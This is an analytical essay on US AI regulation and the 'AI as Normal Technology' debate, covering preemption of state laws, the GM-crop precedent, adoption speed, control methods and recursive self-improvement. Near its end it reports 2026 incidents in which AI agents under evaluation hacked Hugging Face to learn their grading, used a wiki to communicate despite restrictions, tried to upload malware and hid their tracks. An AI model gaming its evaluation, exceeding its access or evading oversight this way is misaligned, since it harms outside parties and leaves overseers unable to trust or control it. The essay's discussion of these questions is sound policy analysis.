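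Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, opposed the ban and made the most thorough use of continuity framing that day. She said that AI was "merely a continuation" of Silicon Valley's past sins. She reminded members that for a decade before chatbots, AI had been used on people rather than by them. One system had cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas, and another had falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. She asked, in effect, why companies were still releasing chatbots that exploited children if existing agencies and general rules were taking care of AI.

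Her examples don't prove that those harms were legal, and better enforcement of old laws might have prevented some of them. But the examples do count against a ban on new state laws. A state AI law that only repeats existing law just adds some paperwork for companies, while one that goes further covers something existing law didn't. Thierer's best reply is that the burdens of many of these additions would outweigh their benefits, but that has to be settled law by law, and the ban covered all of them.

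The House passed the budget bill with the ban in it, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise failed. He had negotiated a shorter, five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she withdrew her support, partly because she feared for state laws protecting children and musicians. Senators had argued about children, songwriters and broadband money, and very little about whether AI was old or new.

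Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president can't preempt state law by order alone, so he also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt it. California and New York had both enacted their laws on frontier models by the end of the year.

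### Crops that were both new and familiar

The United States had this argument before, about genetically modified crops. In 1986 the Reagan White House published a framework for biotechnology based on the view that existing laws were mostly adequate. It divided regulation among the FDA, the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency. Regulators were to focus more on the product, such as a tomato, than on the process that made it, which is the same distinction Ng made between applications and technology almost 40 years later.

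In 1993 the OECD proposed "substantial equivalence" as a way for food regulators to decide whether a modified crop was familiar enough. Scientists would compare the modified food with its conventional counterpart, and if the two matched in the ways that mattered, regulators could treat them as equally safe.

Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer attacked the idea in *Beyond 'Substantial Equivalence'*, a 1999 commentary in *Nature*. They argued that nobody had defined how different a food could be before it stopped being equivalent. Their main example was a soybean that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Regulators had compared its protein, fatty acids, vitamins and other components with those of ordinary soybeans, and had assumed that the known genetic difference didn't affect whether it was safe to eat. Millstone and his colleagues called the concept pseudo-scientific and said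 it mainly served as an excuse for not requiring toxicological tests.

They also pointed out that the developer couldn't have patented the soybean unless it differed from all earlier varieties. Companies told patent offices that their crops were new while telling food regulators that the crops were much the same as the old ones.

Peter Kearns and Paul Mayers, replying in Nature, wrote that substantial equivalence was a tool for guiding a safety assessment and not a substitute for one. The plant scientists Anthony Trewavas and Christopher Leaver objected that conventional breeding also changes plants, and that nobody demanded the same tests of its products. Their objection is strong, because a worry about unexpected changes in a plant should apply to any method that causes them.

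The two statements about the soybean are compatible. A patent office assesses novelty and a food regulator assesses safety, and a bean with a new gene can be safe to eat. In 2016 a large review by the National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Regulators seem to have reached the right conclusion about food, even if Millstone and his colleagues were right that similar ingredients don't prove a food is safe.

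AI companies can similarly promise investors a revolution while telling legislators that AI is a tool. That isn't necessarily dishonest either, because existing law can handle a revolutionary product well. But the soybean's developer had laboratory measurements of both beans, and critics could argue about whether it had measured the right things. Montgomery and Ng offered no measurements to show that a large language model resembles a wrench or a motor in the ways that matter for safety, so a skeptical senator had nothing to check.

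## The case for AI as normal technology, and the case against

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also think people should treat AI like earlier technologies. But unlike Montgomery and Ng, they have made predictions that a senator could check. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, is the most developed case for worrying less about AI than many experts do. New York Times columnist Ezra Klein called it "extremely influential" when introducing a 2026 interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power*. So far, events have supported the essay's claim that AI will change the economy slowly more than its claim that people will keep AI under control.

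### What they mean by normal

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI resembles other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe today's AI as a tool people can control, to predict that AI's largest effects will take decades, and to recommend that people keep control of AI. They think keeping control requires neither drastic laws nor scientific breakthroughs.

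Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. AI might be controllable today but not in 2030. A legislator might doubt the prediction but still prefer to treat AI as a tool because that keeps its makers responsible, which was Bender's reason for calling it a tool.

AI can be a normal technology without being old or harmless. The dangers Narayanan and Kapoor list include heavy job losses in some occupations, greater inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers that "normal" didn't mean "just like a hammer or a toothbrush".

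In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep growing quickly. Their argument therefore doesn't rely on the forecast, common at the 2018 hearings, that general AI is decades away. They add that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title for their original essay, except that it wouldn't have conveyed their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence.

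The word "normal" has confused people besides Scott Peters. A contributor to the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* called the phrase "very liable to being misinterpreted". In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education, Watters (2026) treats calling AI normal as a rhetorical move. A lawmaker who hears only the title *AI as Normal Technology* could easily mistake it for another version of the everyday-use claim.

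### From a new model to a changed economy

The prediction of slow effects depends on separating what AI can do from what people do with it. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, divides the process into four stages:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks, or standard tests | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
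| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps workers | Making a capable model reliable |
| Early adoption | People creating simple apps for themselves | Surveys | The time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic statistics | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

A sudden breakthrough at the first stage doesn't necessarily speed up the last. The essay's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little at first from installing electric power. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics.

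Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of the cases it flagged in testing were ones doctors had already recognized.

Many people can also use a technology for only a small share of their time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours, which implies that people were about 25 percent more productive while using AI. A better model could raise that 25 percent immediately, but the number of hours people use AI depends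 on their habits.

The evidence on high-stakes uses is limited because much of it comes from about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these programs still use decades-old statistical methods, which suggests that courts and insurers are slow to change. But anybody can rent an AI agent for a few dollars without a court's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework covers everything people call AI, so it has a milder version of the problem with the GPS example, which is that experience with one kind of system may not apply to another.

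### Control and resilience

Many people who fear superintelligence expect AI to become more capable and therefore more powerful, so they prioritize alignment, which means making sure AI systems' goals match people's. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they would intervene earlier, by preventing capable systems from gaining much power.

Narayanan and Kapoor take their methods for controlling AI agents mostly from ordinary engineering. An operator can give an agent access only to the files it needs, monitor it for strange behaviour, make its actions reversible and install a circuit breaker that stops it automatically. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the company to lose business to a less careful rival.

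"AI as Normal Technology" uses the term "speculative" for the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system does enormous harm by pursuing something its makers didn't intend. The term means that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research might settle the question. The paper compares this risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

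"AI as Normal Technology" puts no number on the risk from AI, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This reasoning rules out Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million as well as the much higher estimates of people who fear AI. It also means the essay gives no grounds for calling the risk small. The asteroid was a speculative risk too, and astronomers responded by measuring it more carefully.

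Instead of trying to predict dangers, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pursue resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage from surprises. They admit that some policies would help in one future and do harm in another:

| Policy | If AI is normal technology | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more research on risks | Helps | Helps |
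| Letting anybody download powerful models | Helps, by spreading defences and competition | Could put uncontrollable systems in many hands |
| Licences that limit who may build powerful models | Harms, by concentrating power | Could help to contain them |

They recommend all the policies in the first row and, cautiously, the one in the second. The caution is sensible because a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded the way it can repeal a licensing law.

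### If AI can do everything a person can

The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, and do it better. If it will, theahura thinks it follows almost by definition that no jobs will be left. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing any task that AI can't yet do, then train the next model on the recordings. Theahura has heard no good reason why this wouldn't work, even for the job of managing other AI systems. This argument counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that specifying and supervising AI's work will become a large part of what people do.

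One reply from those who see AI as normal technology is that when a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to work that machines can't do. This holds only as long as such work exists. A better reply comes from Narayanan's slides, which quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that people should stop training as radiologists. Radiology is now projected to grow for decades, and apparently not because anyone has found something radiologists do better than AI. So a job can survive without a human advantage, at least in a field with strict rules and anxious patients. Accountants and programmers may not have the same protection.

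Narayanan and Kapoor have also conceded part of the objection. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) with three of the people who wrote AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. Both camps agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", and that it would not be one if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. They defined strong AGI as systems that can learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply.

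The two camps therefore disagree mainly about when and how this will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company can build such a system in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from experience in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The three AI 2027 authors gave median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

The joint article also contains a shared forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In November 2026, a year after the article, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and a computer checked every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196* (2026).

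The proof is strong evidence for the critics' view of what AI can do. It doesn't quite refute the forecast, because Alpöge guided the work and some people wouldn't call mathematics a science. It also fits one part of the essay, where Narayanan and Kapoor expected fast progress in tasks like chess, in which a program can practise easily and mistakes do no harm. A computer can check a proof without experimenting on anybody, whereas a new drug has to be tested on patients. But they thought few important tasks were like chess, and the proof suggests there may be more than they supposed.

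Forecasting events such as elections was one of two areas in which Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect AI to outdo trained people by much. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that people's abilities depend on tools and training, not just biology. Chess rewards enormous amounts of calculation, but they think that in forecasting, a trained team with fairly simple software can already extract almost all the useful information from the data. Contests between such teams and AI systems could show who is right.

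The other area was persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a study in which some tests only asked people whether they believed a claim, and others asked them to donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity willingly, so the donation tests are weak evidence of whether AI could talk somebody into doing something dangerous. The criticism is fair, but it makes their own prediction hard to test, because researchers can't ethically persuade people to do themselves serious harm.

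Evidence from office work gives Narayanan and Kapoor more support. GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, trials in which professionals use AI for realistic work generally find a modest benefit, and AI mostly helps the professionals instead of replacing them. This supports the claim that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how useful AI is at work. It is weaker evidence that the gap between scores and usefulness will last, since the trials date from early 2025 or before and the models have improved a lot.

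### How fast the effects arrive

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is a good point, because even an entirely unprecedented technology might spread gradually if the same slow offices had to adopt it. Slow adoption may therefore be due more to the offices than to AI itself.

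Slow adoption is still reassuring, whatever its cause, to a legislator worried about sudden mass unemployment. The estimated productivity gain in 2024 was less than one percentage point, which is too small to suggest that AI was doing a large share of the country's work. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable.

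The productivity estimate supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the last stage, the effect on the economy. But it is a national average and can hide losses in particular occupations, such as the copywriters and translators the essay mentions. It is also two years old, so it can't show whether a rapid change has begun since. Vinsel's remark is more recent, but it is about how people adopt AI, not how AI affects their jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued. Productivity in 2024 is little help in judging that possibility.

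Narayanan and Kapoor reply that critics confuse access with use. Their guide reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but had only about 200 million a year later. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day. They admit that AI feels faster than earlier technologies, and they think this is because each new AI ability reaches everybody at once, so people have to decide immediately whether to use it. People came to the internet gradually, as computers and connections got cheaper.

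Slow adoption is less reassuring when the harm is deliberate. A hospital has to retrain its staff before it benefits much from AI, but a criminal attacking the hospital needs only one program that works.

### Systems that act on their own

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to fears of runaway AI by arguing that organisations don't give important jobs to untested systems. They imagined telling a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody put it in charge of anything important. This argument assumes that a system can fail its early tests without hurting anyone outside the test.

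In 2026, AI tests affected outsiders. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions.

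OpenAI agents also attacked a software repository, a site from which programmers download code, and tried to upload malicious software to it. Kapoor and Narayanan mention incidents at Anthropic too, and link to a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during a cybersecurity test. The OpenAI agents were being evaluated, so these cases don't show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour, but they do count against the claim that people can easily control AI.

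Kapoor and Narayanan later wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. These are large concessions, because the 2025 essay had expected AI to be kept under control mostly by market forces, and OpenAI did not lack money or expertise.

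They still reject the view that the incidents mainly reveal a failure of alignment, arguing that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that extra money would therefore do more good spent on control. They also think the incidents support their expectation that problems will show up while they are still small, since the agents did little serious harm, covered their tracks badly and caused a public outcry.

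The first argument is persuasive about that attack, though Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that controlling more capable agents will take new research. The second has a gap. The known cases show that people catch some misbehaviour early, but we can't tell from them how much people miss, because an agent that hid its misbehaviour well wouldn't be on any list of incidents.

### AI that does AI research

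Alexander thinks the dispute depends on recursive self-improvement, and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it. They answer in the guide that the limits on AI's power are mostly outside the technology. A better design doesn't give a system hospital records it isn't allowed to see, or make a clinical trial finish sooner. But they add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that the framework was correct "unless and until" something like this broke the pattern.

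AI developers already use AI to filter data, write better code and set up experiments, according to *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a newsletter article. This probably speeds up the invention of new methods, but writing code is only part of research. Suppose writing code takes up 40 percent of a project and AI reduces that to nothing. The project would then take 60 percent as long, so it would go

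1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as fast

and no further improvement in AI's coding could make it faster. People would still have to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. Both camps agreed in their joint article that automating one part of research moves the bottleneck to another part.

However, the bottleneck may be shrinking. If AI could do nine-tenths of a whole project in almost no time, the same formula would give a tenfold speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, noticed that Anthropic had changed its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to warn that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. Anthropic has a legal reason to mention every risk in that document, but this warning isn't flattering enough to be just advertising.

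*Lossy self-improvement*, another newsletter article, takes a middle position. Explosive progress would require AI systems to keep improving themselves, with each improvement leading to a bigger one and nothing slowing the process down. The article predicts that friction will break these assumptions and that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. It still expects changes large enough to destabilise societies within a few years.

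*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also separates faster improvement in models from faster change in society, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. This distinction is their best argument that a sudden breakthrough would not cause unemployment, because companies would still have to adopt the new models. The argument is weaker for AI companies. A laboratory that uses AI to do its own research needs no customers, has few habits to change and doesn't need a regulator's permission, so it faces almost none of the obstacles that slowed the adoption of electricity in factories. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to see the danger, since they agreed with the team behind AI 2027 that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic and that governments should watch for it.

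### What lawmakers could use it for

The two camps disagree greatly about how dangerous AI is, yet they support many of the same laws. In the joint article, both said that developers of frontier models should disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test the models, and that whistleblowers should have stronger protection. Both opposed giving today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. The disclosure rule resembles part of California's SB 53, so a legislator could accept the lower estimate of the risk and still vote for a frontier AI law.

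Narayanan and Kapoor do oppose some safety laws, but only those they consider too aggressive, such as California's vetoed SB 1047, a legal scholar explains in a Jotwell review of their essay. The scholar adds that their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Since the 2026 incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan have also asked policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

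Ramzanali cited the idea of AI as normal technology before Congress in 2025 to argue that lawmakers already had tools they could use to regulate AI. At the World Bank, Narayanan advised policymakers to improve resilience and help AI spread. The White House has moved in the other direction by renaming AI "Super Intelligence". In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) criticises both that label and warnings about rogue machine minds, arguing that such language misdirects public concern and can derail policy.

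The essay would be hard to cite in support of having Congress block state AI laws. Narayanan and Kapoor credit federal, state and local regulators with helping to make self-driving cars safer, and they recommend having several regulators rather than one in charge of everything. Thierer also thought existing institutions could cope with AI, but he supported the ten-year ban.
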